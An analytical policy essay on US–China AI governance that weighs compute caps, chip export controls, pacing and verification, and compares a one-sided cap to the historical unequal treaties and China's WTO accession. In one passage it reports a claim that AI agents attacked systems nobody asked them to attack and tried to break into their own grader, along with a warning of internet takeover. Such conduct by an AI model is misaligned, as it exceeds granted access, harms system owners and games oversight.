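He thinks this is possible now because Chinese researchers have started to take the extreme risks seriously. Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has developed its own tests for them, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results resembled his company's. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Singer's Carnegie colleague Matt Sheehan recommends "AI safety in parallel", an approach he calls modest and pragmatic but vital. MacCarthy and Schonander want an exchange of technical practices without negotiation, with export controls kept off the agenda altogether.

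One objection to shared testing is that it can show both governments that a model is dangerous without stopping either of them from building the next one. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank, urged officials to bring up slower development, along with safety research, in the September talks. The dialogue and incident channel that the two governments agreed on that month are close to what supporters of narrow talks had asked for, and neither limits development.

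Part of Carnegie's reply is that nobody yet knows how to check a bigger promise. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, call the science of verification "nascent" and say it is not clear what is technically possible. Anton Leicht adds that companies have not agreed on what they would be slowing, which might be the abilities of their models, their use of compute, or the share of their resources that goes into new systems instead of existing ones. A compute cap would settle this, though perhaps not in the way companies or governments would choose.

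Leicht and Singer also suggest what would change Beijing's mind. The Chinese Foreign Ministry dismissed the American calls for pacing as "fearmongering", but Singer says this position may change as Chinese companies find evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. McGuire considers a similar approach, waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis, and rejects it as a gamble on a disaster. Singer's scenario is less drastic, since a laboratory can discover that its model is dangerous without anyone getting hurt. But it depends on China building such a model, and both a China-only cap and tighter chip controls would delay that.

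### Slower at home, chip controls abroad

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, combines parts of several positions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to improve AI more slowly. He argued that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to break into the program that graded their work. Within six to twelve months, he wrote, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

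Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they can, given how hard verification is. Amodei says the steps need not come strictly in this order. He defines pacing as giving companies enough time to make a model safe and outsiders enough time to confirm that it is. Training would continue throughout.

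Amodei has not changed his position on chips. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Anthropic's policy paper from May goes further, asking the government to tighten those controls. It estimates that if Washington also acts against distillation, the United States may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Like McGuire, Anthropic thinks that talks with China work best when the United States has a large lead.

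Anthropic also wants that lead because it thinks that when two countries' companies are nearly level, each feels pressure to release models before testing them properly, and each government hesitates to regulate for fear of falling behind. It considers Chinese safety practice weaker, too. By its count, only three of thirteen leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published tests of whether their models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An American government centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

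In the November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. But in December he said he would support a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports the same condition.

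The two statements are consistent if Amodei expects nobody to meet the condition, and EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) suggests that he largely does. He thought a temporary halt might be worth considering if other major countries joined, but he doubted that it would last. He preferred to slow AI worldwide through measures such as national regulation, chip controls and limits on distillation.

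Anthropic has also said that a real pause would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop "under the same conditions", as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, and that each would need to be able to verify that the others had stopped. So Anthropic, one of the most prominent defenders of chip controls, would accept something very close to an equal cap if a pause ever came. It would presumably want the controls to continue during the pause, so that American companies would still have more chips if the pause collapsed.

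China might ask what it would gain from Amodei's plan. He offers no chips, and his companies-first approach would slow American developers whether or not China signed anything. Until a freeze, Chinese developers would face only the American controls. Some Chinese experts therefore see the whole American debate as an effort to contain their country, Qi (2026) reported in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article for the state-owned *Global Times*.

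Critics in the US point to Amodei's business interests, and he acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or shaping rules to suit itself. Chip controls and limits on distillation do hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Pacing would also slow Anthropic's own products, though this would hurt it less if every rival had to slow down too.

### Does a cap on the country behind reduce the danger?

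If the most advanced models are the most dangerous, a cap that binds only China does not limit them, because American companies build them. The incidents that alarmed Amodei happened at OpenAI and, in milder forms, at other companies, including his own. In the Substack newsletter *America First*, mtslive extends the argument, suggesting that if only one country can produce a frontier model, that country could perhaps slow AI progress by itself.

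A China-only cap might still help indirectly. American companies with a safer lead could test for longer, which is Anthropic's point about close races. But a cap on China wouldn't stop American companies from racing one another, which is the reason for Amodei's second step. Leicht warns that if even one major developer breaks away from an industry agreement, almost as much risk remains. Leaders of American companies, which are already about eight months ahead of their Chinese rivals, were saying in September that they needed to slow down.

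The case for a cap on China is stronger if the worry is misuse. Chinese developers often release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and strip of safeguards. If a dangerous ability first appears in a closed American model, malicious users may get it in an open model once a Chinese company catches up. Lengthening China's lag from eight months to eighteen would give everyone else ten more months to prepare.

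This time can be very valuable. In April, Anthropic gave a few partners early access to Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. Anthropic says that Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month with its help than in all of 2025. A longer delay lets more software makers do the same before attackers have an equally good tool. But the delay only postpones the problem, and its benefit would be smaller if, as Anthropic says, Chinese laboratories have lately been keeping their best models closed.

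A chips-for-caps deal could shorten the delay at first. While China was buying chips up to a one-sided cap, its developers would have more compute than under existing controls, so they would probably catch up sooner. The danger would decrease only later, once the cap began to limit Chinese factories' output. McGuire's policy of controls without any deal does better on this measure as long as the controls hold.

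A cap on China is most useful to people who fear what the Chinese government would do with powerful AI. Anthropic's paper focuses on surveillance, repression and the military, and the limit that matters for those concerns is on Chinese compute, however advanced American models are. But the benefit is smaller if China isn't trying to build the most powerful systems first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence, and concludes that both countries have a vital interest in avoiding such a race.

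Which cap a person supports depends heavily on which danger worries them most. A person who fears an accident with the most capable AI should want limits on American developers first. Someone who mainly fears Chinese power has good reason to want the cap on China, and may see any American limit as a concession to keep small.

### What would Washington get for giving up its lead?

A mutual cap doesn't have to erase the American lead. Suppose China is eight months behind and both countries advance at the same speed. If both agree to stop at the level American companies have reached today, Chinese companies get there in eight months and the lead is gone. If both agree to go half as fast, Chinese companies stay just as far behind in ability and need sixteen months to reach today's American level. An equal training-run threshold resembles the agreement to stop. Limits that slow both countries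 in proportion, such as equal cuts to their expected growth, are closer to the agreement to slow down.

Even if a mutual cap slowed both countries equally, the US lead would probably shrink somewhat, because Chinese developers would have more time to distil American models and read published American research. Keeping the lead would also require Chinese developers to obey the cap, and McGuire says China often breaks its arms control commitments.

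The timing of a pause also matters. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts about AI, has proposed a "Plan A" in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and start again in 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a game-theoretic analysis of such agreements, objects that a late pause lets the country behind catch up just when AI is very capable and a lead is most valuable. Spreading the delay over the whole period of rapid progress avoids much of this problem.

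In the paper's model, both countries can gain from restraint while keeping their shares of strategic control, because they face a lower risk of catastrophe and spend less on development. This result depends on the payoffs the model assumes, and a government that thought the risk of catastrophe was near zero would see little benefit in lowering it. If a government discovers cheating in time, it resumes developing AI when recovering its position is worth the extra cost and risk. Slow inspections would therefore make a mutual cap much more dangerous for whichever country had given up more.

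Washington would gain time. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. He doubted that this was true in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. Washington would also get a limit on the chips China makes for itself and some knowledge of how many it has. Both would have some value even to officials who think the safety fears are exaggerated.

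How much the United States gives up also depends on what it would have done without a deal. It gives up very little in return for a Chinese limit if American companies or Congress are going to slow development anyway, but something valuable if they are not. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, thinks people overestimate what the United States would lose. Around 1960 many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, and Vagle says the claim that slower American development would let China win misreads Chinese capabilities in the same way.

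If Vagle is right, the United States can safely limit itself, but it has less need for China to sign a deal. If McGuire is right that China trails by only eight months, pausing without China could erase the whole US lead within a year. The United States would then badly need China to sign, and Chinese leaders would know that.

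## Would a China-only cap resemble the "unequal treaties"?

Chinese critics could compare a one-sided cap to the "unequal treaties," the Chinese name for the agreements that Britain, Japan, Russia, the United States and other powers forced on China, mainly between 1842 and the early twentieth century. By the 1900s there were more than five hundred, according to *China in the age of unequal treaties*. The Communist Party teaches that it ended this period of humiliation, so its leaders would find it very awkward to sign anything that looked like a return to it. Whether a cap would do so depends on its terms, and some of the old terms are close to ones that negotiators might write today.

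### What the powers took

The Treaty of Nanjing came first, in 1842, after Britain won the First Opium War. Chinese officials signed it on a British warship while the fleet stood ready to attack Nanjing. China gave up Hong Kong and opened five ports to British trade. In a supplementary treaty the next year, Britain gained extraterritoriality, so British people in China answered to British rather than Chinese courts. It also gained a "most-favoured-nation" clause, which entitled it to any concession China later made to another country. In the treaties of Tianjin in 1858, Britain, France, Russia and the United States won access to more ports and the right to keep diplomatic missions in Beijing. Japan took Taiwan in the Treaty of Shimonoseki in 1895, after defeating China in a war over Korea.

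Chinese writers object both to the force behind these treaties and to how little the foreigners promised in return. *Unequal Treaties Revisited* (Ding, 2026) explains that China could no longer set its own tariffs and that the most-favoured-nation clauses locked it into its concessions. Guo Songtao, who became China's first minister to Britain in 1876, noted that China charged 5% on all foreign goods. Britain, France and the United States charged much more, up to 100% on some items.

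Foreign jurisdiction could produce absurdly different outcomes for people caught in the same raid. Dong Wang's *The Dissemination of International Law and the Study of the Unequal Treaties* describes a 1929 police raid on Shanghai gambling dens. A Chinese court dealt with about 160 Chinese defendants, jailing some for fifty days and fining others between $200 and $450. The British court had to use a law from the time of Henry VIII, and only ordered its defendants to stay away from such places. The Spanish court cautioned and released its defendants because Spanish law apparently allowed that kind of gambling. Two Russians, whose government had given up extraterritoriality in 1924, got fifty days in jail and a $200 fine from the Chinese court.

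European states had once granted extraterritoriality to each other, as England and France did in 1606. Two Chinese lawyers of the 1920s and 1930s, Liu Shishun and Zeng Youhao, pointed out that the privilege was one-sided in China, since Chinese people living in Europe or America had no matching right. Extraterritoriality in China ended in 1943.

### The arms ban of 1901

The Boxer Protocol of September 1901 went further than any of these. The Boxers, an anti-foreign movement, had besieged the foreign missions in Beijing with the imperial court's support, and foreign armies had then occupied the capital. The powers presented their demands on December 22, 1900, and the emperor accepted all of them five days later. An index to the US State Department's papers summarises an earlier report by Edwin Conger, the American minister in Beijing, who thought that the powers would have to devise a plan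 and that China "will be compelled to accept it".

In the *Boxer Protocol (Peking)* (1901), eleven powers, including the United States, made China pay 450 million taels of silver, then worth about $330 million, over thirty-nine years at 4% interest. China also had to demolish the forts between Beijing and the sea and let foreign troops hold twelve points along the route. It gave up control of a district of the capital where foreign powers kept guards and Chinese people had no right to live.

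Under Article V, China agreed to ban imports of arms and ammunition, along with "materials exclusively used" for making them. The emperor had already announced a two-year ban in August. Further edicts could extend it by two years at a time "in case of necessity recognized by the Powers". China issued the ban itself, but foreign governments would judge whether it needed to continue. They also had to work out which materials it covered, and the State Department's index lists correspondence on that question and a commission on how to enforce the ban.

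Article V of the Boxer Protocol resembles today's chip controls more than it resembles a compute cap. Both cut off foreign supplies without restricting domestic factories, so China's arsenals could keep making guns in 1902, much as Huawei keeps making chips now. A chips-for-caps deal would do almost the opposite, letting in more foreign chips but eventually limiting what Chinese factories could add. A Chinese critic could fairly point out that even the powers that imposed the Boxer Protocol did not restrict what China made for itself.

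Because of the word "exclusively," a ban worded like Article V would not cover chips that serve hospitals and online shops as well as the military. But a cap on China's whole compute stock would limit civilian uses along with military ones.

### How a legal complaint became a political symbol

The phrase "unequal treaties" became common long after most of the treaties were signed. By the mid-1920s more than a dozen Chinese books had it in their titles, and writers of every political leaning were using it. One such writer, Zhang Tinghao, wrote in 1926 that the treaties gave imperialists rights and left the Chinese with obligations. Dong Wang's article *The Discourse of Unequal Treaties in Modern China* (2003) treats the phrase as a political symbol that rival forces used to build Chinese nationalism.

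Some Americans accepted the complaint. In 1927 the Porter Resolution called for US treaty relations with China to be on "an equitable and reciprocal basis".

After 1949 the People's Republic made "full polemical use" of the idea of unequal treaties, in Dong Wang's words. It also made equality part of its diplomacy through the Five Principles of Peaceful Co-existence, which China and India included in a 1954 agreement on Tibet. The principles include respect for sovereignty and "equality and mutual benefit". In 1996 President Jiang Zemin told officials they must become adept at using international law as "a weapon" to defend the state's interests.

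The version of this history that younger Chinese people know dates mostly from the 1990s. Zheng Wang's *Never Forget National Humiliation*, reviewed in Fredman's *Chinese Exceptionalism* (2012), describes how this happened. Under Mao, schools taught history as class struggle and stressed the party's victories. After the Tiananmen protests of 1989, party leaders decided that they had neglected ideological education, and in 1991 they began a patriotic education campaign that mainly blamed foreign powers, instead of class enemies, for China's suffering. In 1995 the party chose a hundred national sites for this teaching, nearly two-thirds of them about wars and conflicts. Hong Kong now has similar material, such as Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *Unequal Treaties in Modern Chinese History*, which begins with the illegal opium trade and says that Britain's victory "forced" China to sign the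 Treaty of Nanjing.

Chinese officials still argue about the results of these treaties, above all Taiwan. In October, China Daily's *Shared history binds Chinese people across the Strait* (2026) called the anniversary of the island's return in 1945 a historical memory shared by both sides of the strait. In December, *World War 2 Era Declarations And A Goal To Reunite Taiwan* (Qin, 2026), written for Indian readers by China's consul general in Mumbai, Qin Jie, relied on the Cairo and Potsdam declarations, in which the Allies said that Japan must give Taiwan back.

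On trade and technology, Chinese ministries express the same ideas in milder language. When a reporter asked about new American tariffs, which could double to 40% if talks failed, the Foreign Ministry's spokesman called for consultation based on "equality, mutual respect and mutual benefit", which is close to the wording of 1954 (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on November 26, 2026*). In September the Commerce Ministry said it opposed unilateral sanctions without United Nations authorisation or a basis in international law (CGTN, *Ministry of Commerce*, 2026).

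There is no clear example of a Chinese official or commentator calling the chip controls, or a proposed compute cap, an unequal treaty. The usual words are "suppression" and "bullying". Beijing used "bullying" in May 2025 when Washington warned companies against using Huawei's AI chips, according to *美国警告使用华为芯片 北京称"霸凌"* (2025), a Chinese-language report by the German broadcaster DW. In *打压中国,美国新芯片政策难如愿*, on the *Global Times* website, the commentator Wang Ning argued that Washington still meant to hold back Chinese AI, but had shifted from stopping China getting chips to stopping anyone using Chinese ones.

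The simplest explanation for the absence of the phrase "unequal treaty" so far is that nobody has asked China to sign anything. Export controls are American law, so they cannot be an unequal treaty, but a signed cap could be. The phrase's absence therefore gives little reassurance about how Chinese writers would describe a deal.

Ding, a doctoral candidate in law at the University of Bern, has compared recent American trade agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia to the unequal treaties. Most of their clauses begin "Malaysia shall" or "Cambodia shall". Cambodia promised never to challenge certain American tax measures at the World Trade Organization, while the United States promised almost nothing comparable. Ding objects mainly to the text and to which side keeps the right to complain.

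### Can economic pressure void a treaty?

Before the First World War, lawyers generally considered a treaty valid even if the victor in a war had forced it on the defeated country. *The Nullity of Treaties Imposed by Unlawful Coercion, in Historical Perspective* (Yáñez-Barnuevo, 2022) traces how this changed after governments renounced war in the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928 and then banned the threat or use of force in the UN Charter. Article 52 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if a state obtained it "by the threat or use of force" in violation of the Charter's principles. A treaty like the Boxer Protocol, which China accepted while foreign armies occupied Beijing, would almost certainly be void under that rule today.

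The difficulty is the meaning of "force". Many developing countries wanted it to include economic and political pressure, and nineteen of them proposed an amendment to say so, but Western governments wanted it to mean only armed force. The nineteen withdrew their amendment, and in exchange the conference adopted a separate declaration, which the United Nations (1969) published with the Final Act. The declaration condemns pressure "in any form", including political and economic pressure, that forces a state into a treaty in violation of sovereign equality and free consent. But it does not void such treaties, and Just Security, a website on law and national security, calls it non-binding.

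China joined the Vienna Convention in 1997. The United States signed it in 1970 but has never ratified it. This makes little difference here because Article 52 also reflects customary law, which binds countries that have not joined. A cap that China signed to get chips would therefore be valid, even if the American controls had hurt China badly. Chinese legal scholars would probably agree. Dong Wang writes that they have mostly treated great differences in power as a political matter and defended the legal equality of states.

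Article 52 could even protect the United States. If China threatened war to win limits on American AI, as in the scenario from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the United States would have the better claim that the treaty was void.

The declaration could still help Beijing in an argument. If Washington announced that it would restrict China's chip supply until China signed, as Goldstein and Salib's talk of "throttling" might suggest, a Chinese diplomat could quote the declaration accurately and make the US position sound rather damning.

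### Holding a cap up against the old treaties

China's consent would be much freer than it was in 1842 or 1901, because China could refuse a cap and keep building data centers with Huawei chips without being invaded. Whether the consent would be entirely free depends on what counts as normal trade. If a country may decide for itself what its companies sell, then offering chips in exchange for a cap is ordinary bargaining, and the offer leaves China no worse off. If normal trade means the trade that existed before October 2022, then Washington took away access to chips and would be demanding a cap to restore it. The first view seems stronger as long as the United States restricts chips for its own security, but it weakens if officials tighten the restrictions to get China to sign.

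Unlike the Boxer indemnity of 1901, a China-only cap would be part of a bargain. China would get access to better chips, although its companies would still have to buy them. It is hard to say how much that access is worth, given that Beijing has been reluctant to let the H200 in. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. If so, China would be accepting a lasting limit on Huawei in return for something it could partly do without, which might be a bad bargain.

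A China-only cap would lack reciprocity in much the same way as the tariff treaties, which fixed China's duties but not Britain's. Its purpose could make this inequality worse. Phillips-Robins and Tan want American rules to focus on keeping "America's total compute ahead", which is a normal aim for a national policy. In a treaty with the same aim, China would be agreeing in writing to stay behind.

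A defender of the cap could answer that the United States would have obligations too, since it would have to license the chips. In 1901, by contrast, the powers promised little more than to withdraw most of their troops. If half of the clauses began "the United States shall", the agreement would be harder to attack in the way that Ding attacks the Cambodian one. But a sceptical reader might not think the obligations equal, because the United States would have to stop blocking chip sales, while China would have to accept a ceiling on an industry.

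Inspectors would be the most direct reminder of foreign jurisdiction. Zeng Jize, a Chinese diplomat who served in London and Paris from 1878, accepted that foreign diplomats should be immune from local law but objected to extending that immunity to ordinary foreigners. His distinction still works fairly well. Giving American inspectors limited immunity for their official work, and holding them to Chinese law for everything else, would be nothing like the Shanghai courts. China already admits international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and in November the Foreign Ministry used that treaty to press Japan to destroy the chemical weapons it abandoned in China.

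The convention, however, applies the same rules to every member. Inspections of Chinese data centers by American officials, with no Chinese officials allowed into American ones, would be much more uncomfortable, and Chinese television would presumably show them. Checks that rely on the chips themselves would be less visible. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was considering in April, would make companies verify where their exported chips are. This would avoid sending inspectors, but a foreign company would be tracking equipment inside China.

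The old treaties tended to last. Britain kept extraterritoriality for a century, and the Boxer indemnity was to run until 1940. A five-year cap that could be renewed only if both governments agreed would avoid this objection. A cap that continued until Washington decided that Chinese AI was safe would resemble Article V quite closely, because the foreign governments also judged whether the need for that article continued. Even a five-year cap could have lasting effects if AI developed fastest in those years, but that concern is more about strategy than the form of the treaty.

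China also had no easy way out of the old treaties. Zeng Youhao argued in 1931 that it could escape some of them through *rebus sic stantibus*, the doctrine that a treaty stops binding when the conditions behind it have substantially changed. A modern cap would probably have an exit clause, and should, because under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention a country generally cannot leave a treaty that lacks one unless the parties meant to allow it. The penalty for leaving would probably be a return to chip controls, and China would keep the chips it had already received. Scher and colleagues' draft is stricter and would require a departing country to remove its large clusters or make them unusable. Their rule covers both countries, but in a China-only cap it would mean that China could leave only by removing or disabling its large clusters, while the United States could leave by cancelling some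 licences.

### Would Beijing use the phrase?

China might well compare a China-only cap to the unequal treaties, and it would have a reasonable case. The United States signed both the Tianjin treaties and the Boxer Protocol, so the same foreign power would again be asking for one-sided terms, this time on the technology that both governments consider most important for their future military and economic strength. The cap's legality would do little to answer the objection in China, where the standard complaint is that the old treaties were lawful under rules the foreign powers had written.

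Good evidence also suggests that Beijing applies the idea selectively. Russia took a very large territory from China in treaties of 1858 and 1860, but China settled the modern border in agreements of 1991 and 2004 that left almost all of it Russian. China belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets it keep nuclear weapons but bars most other members from having them. It joined the World Trade Organization on terms that some Chinese critics called unequal. In each case Beijing decided that the benefits or the relationship justified the terms, despite the history.

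The party has some control over whether the comparison gets made. In 2006 it closed *Bingdian*, a supplement to the newspaper *China Youth Daily*, after *Bingdian* published a criticism of a history textbook, and then sacked the editors. Newspapers could present the deal as a victory over American export controls if Beijing wanted it, or call it an "unequal treaty" if Beijing wanted better terms. Officials could then tell the Americans that the public would never accept the deal.

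Zheng Wang thinks leaders have less freedom than this suggests. Because the party claims to have ended the humiliation, each crisis tests its credibility and pushes it towards a harder line. Fredman, who admires the book, objects that Wang proves this for only two cases, the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision between an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter in 2001.

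In the second case, Beijing demanded a full apology, and the American ambassador sent a letter that used the words "very sorry" twice without accepting blame for the collision. Chinese media presented it as an apology, and the crew went home after eleven days. If the text of a cap included even a light limit on the United States, Chinese leaders might similarly be able to describe it at home as a rule for both countries.

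## Why did China accept one-sided terms to join the WTO?

In December 2001 China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets the rules for most world trade, on terms that bound no other member. China had first applied to the WTO's predecessor in 1986. It was not under military threat when it joined, and it could have stayed out. This is the best modern evidence that Beijing might sign a one-sided compute cap, but the strength of that evidence depends on what China got in return and how the terms worked out.

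### What China accepted

A government that joins the WTO signs an accession protocol, usually about two pages of standard text. China's had eleven pages and nine annexes, and it incorporated 143 paragraphs from a longer report (Julia Ya Qin, *"WTO-Plus" Obligations and Their Implications for the WTO Legal System*, 2003). Some clauses gave China extra duties, such as translating every trade regulation into English, French or Spanish within ninety days. Others reduced the rights it would otherwise have had as a member. Four clauses of the protocol (WTO, *Accession of the People's Republic of China*, 2001) matter most here.

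Section 15 is about dumping, which means selling goods abroad for less than at home. A country that finds dumping may charge an extra duty to make up the difference. Section 15 let investigators disregard Chinese prices unless the producers could clearly show that they worked under market conditions. Suppose a Chinese factory sold a bicycle for $80 both at home and abroad. The factory would not be dumping by the ordinary test, but investigators could use costs from another country, decide the bicycle was worth $120, and charge a 50% duty. This power was to expire after fifteen years.

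Section 16 was a safeguard against sudden increases in Chinese exports. WTO rules let any member temporarily restrict a surge of imports, but generally from all suppliers at once and only for "serious injury" to its own producers. Under section 16, a country could restrict Chinese goods alone if they caused or threatened "material injury", a lower standard. If the blocked goods then surged into a third country, that country could restrict them too. The clause was to last twelve years.

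Section 18 required a review of China's compliance every year for eight years, with a final review by the tenth year. Sixteen WTO bodies took part before the review went to the General Council, which includes all members. An ordinary member of China's size was reviewed every four years, and other governments could not use that review to enforce specific obligations.

Section 11.3 of China's accession protocol banned China from taxing exports, apart from products listed in an annex, and the ban had no end date. WTO rules leave most members free to tax their exports.

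The WTO did not explain anywhere in the hundreds of pages why China needed special rules. Qin infers that the main reason was China's importance in world trade and investment, and asks whether a member should have more obligations just because it is large.

### What the United States gave

The United States had charged normal tariffs on Chinese goods since 1980, but the president had to renew this treatment every year and Congress could disapprove. After the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, members of Congress regularly tried to end it or attach conditions to it. Losing normal status would have sharply raised tariffs on some goods. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Permanent Normal Trade Relations and U.S.-China Tariffs* (2025), the normal American tariff on wheeled toys is zero, while the rate for countries without normal status is 70%.

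The United States agreed to make the normal rates permanent, a status called "permanent normal trade relations" that needed only an ordinary statute. The House passed the bill on May 24, 2000, by 237 votes to 197, according to the U.S. House's *Final Vote Results for Roll Call 228* (2000). The bill had the support of 164 Republicans and 73 Democrats, but most Democrats voted against it. Minutes earlier the House had rejected, by 258 to 176, a motion to set conditions for withdrawing the status if China attacked or blockaded Taiwan. The Senate approved the bill by 83 to 15 on September 19, and President Bill Clinton signed it in October. The act also wrote the special safeguard into American law and required a yearly report to Congress on China's compliance.

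To win those votes, the administration stressed how little it was giving up. Clinton (2000), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, called the agreement "the equivalent of a one-way street", because China would open its markets while the United States would only keep its own as open as they already were. Charlene Barshefsky, the US trade representative, called it "a one-way deal" in a *Foreign Affairs Briefing on U.S.-China Trade Relations* (2000). In *Trade Policy and the Rule of Law*, a speech from the same year, she said the United States would change none of its laws "controlling the export of sensitive technology".

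A president could not make this argument for a chips-for-caps deal, because chip relief would loosen those controls. He could tell Congress that only China had accepted a limit, but he would still have to defend letting China have more chips.

### Why Beijing wanted to join

China's leaders were not always keen to join. Zhu Rongji, who became premier in 1998, was at first less interested in joining than President Jiang Zemin, according to *China and the WTO* (Fewsmith 1999), a political scientist's account written days after the final US–China agreement. Zhu wanted to reform China's state-owned companies and worried that foreign pressure would be too much for them. Later he came to see the pressure as useful, because competition would force state monopolies to improve, break up or close, and the government could subsidise fewer of them.

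China also had economic reasons to accept the terms. About 40% of its economy was linked to foreign trade by then, and after the Asian financial crisis Beijing wanted more exports and foreign investment. Permanent trade status did not lower American tariffs, but it let companies build export factories in China without worrying about the annual vote in Congress. Chinese officials also expected the terms to get worse if they waited, and feared that Taiwan might join first.

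Along with duties, WTO membership gave China the right to help write new trade rules and bring complaints against other members, including the United States. In 2003 it was one of eight members that won a case against American steel tariffs, which President George W. Bush then lifted. Joining also let Jiang say that the world had recognised China as a great power, which would have been harder to claim if China had only made promises to Washington.

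Joining through a multilateral organisation did not get China gentler terms. Much of their content came from bilateral talks, whose results the WTO combined and applied to every member, and Qin cites a report that the yearly review was included mainly because the United States insisted. But China signed its agreement with an organisation it was joining, and most of the special measures that other members could use against its exports had an end date. Most of its extra duties, such as the translations and a promise to let markets set nearly all prices, had no end date. It is hard to tell how much the dates swayed Chinese leaders in 1999, though Beijing certainly kept track of them later.

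### The attacks on Zhu Rongji

Zhu flew to Washington in April 1999 with a better offer than American companies had expected. Clinton's foreign policy advisers wanted to accept it. His domestic advisers argued that Congress would reject the deal without more protection for unions and for industries that competed with Chinese ones, and Clinton sided with them. The trade representative's office then posted a seventeen-page list of Zhu's concessions on its website.

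The list gave Zhu's opponents in China something to attack. Ministries that stood to lose from the concessions began to object openly, and the minister in charge of telecommunications reportedly offered to resign. Internet writers and student demonstrators called Zhu a "traitor". Some critics almost at once linked his offer to the history of "unequal treaties" by calling it the "new 21 demands", after the demands Japan made in 1915 to try to turn China into a colony. Officials who had worked on the deal backed away from it. The trade minister called the American list inaccurate, and Jiang told an internal meeting that China had waited thirteen years and could wait another thirteen.

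In May NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the anger grew. Li Peng, Zhu's predecessor as premier, reportedly criticised Zhu at a meeting of the Politburo, the party's top leadership, for acting as a separate centre of power, for what he had said in the United States, and for reforming too fast. Li did not accuse Zhu of exceeding his instructions or say that China should stay out of the WTO. Fewsmith concludes that Zhu was a scapegoat for Jiang's policy and had made many enemies in the bureaucracy. Fewsmith's account relies on anonymous interviews, so the details of these closed meetings are uncertain.

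The two governments signed on November 15, 1999, after six days of hard bargaining, on terms that seemed about as strong as those of April. The nationalist campaign helped delay the agreement by seven months but apparently did not improve it much for China. Fewsmith thinks that if Clinton had accepted the deal in April, Zhu would have gone home to applause, though some of it would have been insincere.

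Zhu's worst problem was that his offer became public while he had received nothing in return. A Chinese official who offered to limit the country's compute would face the same problem, probably a worse one, if the offer leaked before Washington had promised any chips. American officials would also be tempted to publish it, as they were in 1999, to win over Congress and industry.

### What happened to the clauses

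The yearly review ended on time, with a last session in November 2011 at which Michael Punke gave the American remarks (*The China Transitional Review Of The Protocol Of Accession*, 2011). The review had not worked very well. In the first round, in 2002, China refused to give written answers to written questions, and the General Council reached no conclusions. The safeguard expired in December 2013, four years after President Barack Obama used it to put tariffs on Chinese tyres.

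The WTO's review of China's compliance has ended, but the United States continues its own because American law requires a yearly report. The US Trade Representative's office scheduled another hearing for September 30, 2026 (USTR, 2026). An earlier edition of the report found that after 23 years in the WTO, China still had "a state-directed, non-market approach" to trade. China's Commerce Ministry has responded since 2023 with its own yearly report on American compliance, which accuses the United States of "trade bullying" (MOFCOM, 2025).

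The ban on export taxes caused more trouble. In March 2012 the United States complained about Chinese limits on exports of rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum, and the European Union and Japan brought similar cases. China had already lost a case on other raw materials. According to USTR's *Measures Related to the Exportation of Rare Earths, Tungsten and Molybdenum*, China defended its export taxes as environmental protection and its quotas as conservation. WTO judges considered and rejected the conservation argument. They ruled in 2014 that China could not use an environmental defence for the taxes at all because of its promises in the protocol. A member that had not made those promises could have taxed the same exports without needing a defence.

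China removed the quotas and taxes in 2015. But the rare-earth controls it introduced in 2025, and suspended after the Busan meeting, use export licences, which section 11.3 does not cover. Beijing justified the controls on national security grounds, much as Washington justifies its chip controls. The clause therefore bound China permanently but did not stop it from restricting the same metals in another way.

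Section 15 caused the longest argument. On December 12, 2016, one day after the fifteen years ran out, China complained to the WTO about the European Union's antidumping methods. Beijing held that investigators now had to use Chinese prices as they would anyone else's. But only one subparagraph had expired, the one that allowed other methods when Chinese producers could not show market conditions. The opening words of section 15 still mention "a methodology that is not based on a strict comparison" with Chinese prices. *Interpreting Paragraph 15 of China's Protocol of Accession*, a trade law journal article, argued that nothing in the text automatically made China a market economy in 2016.

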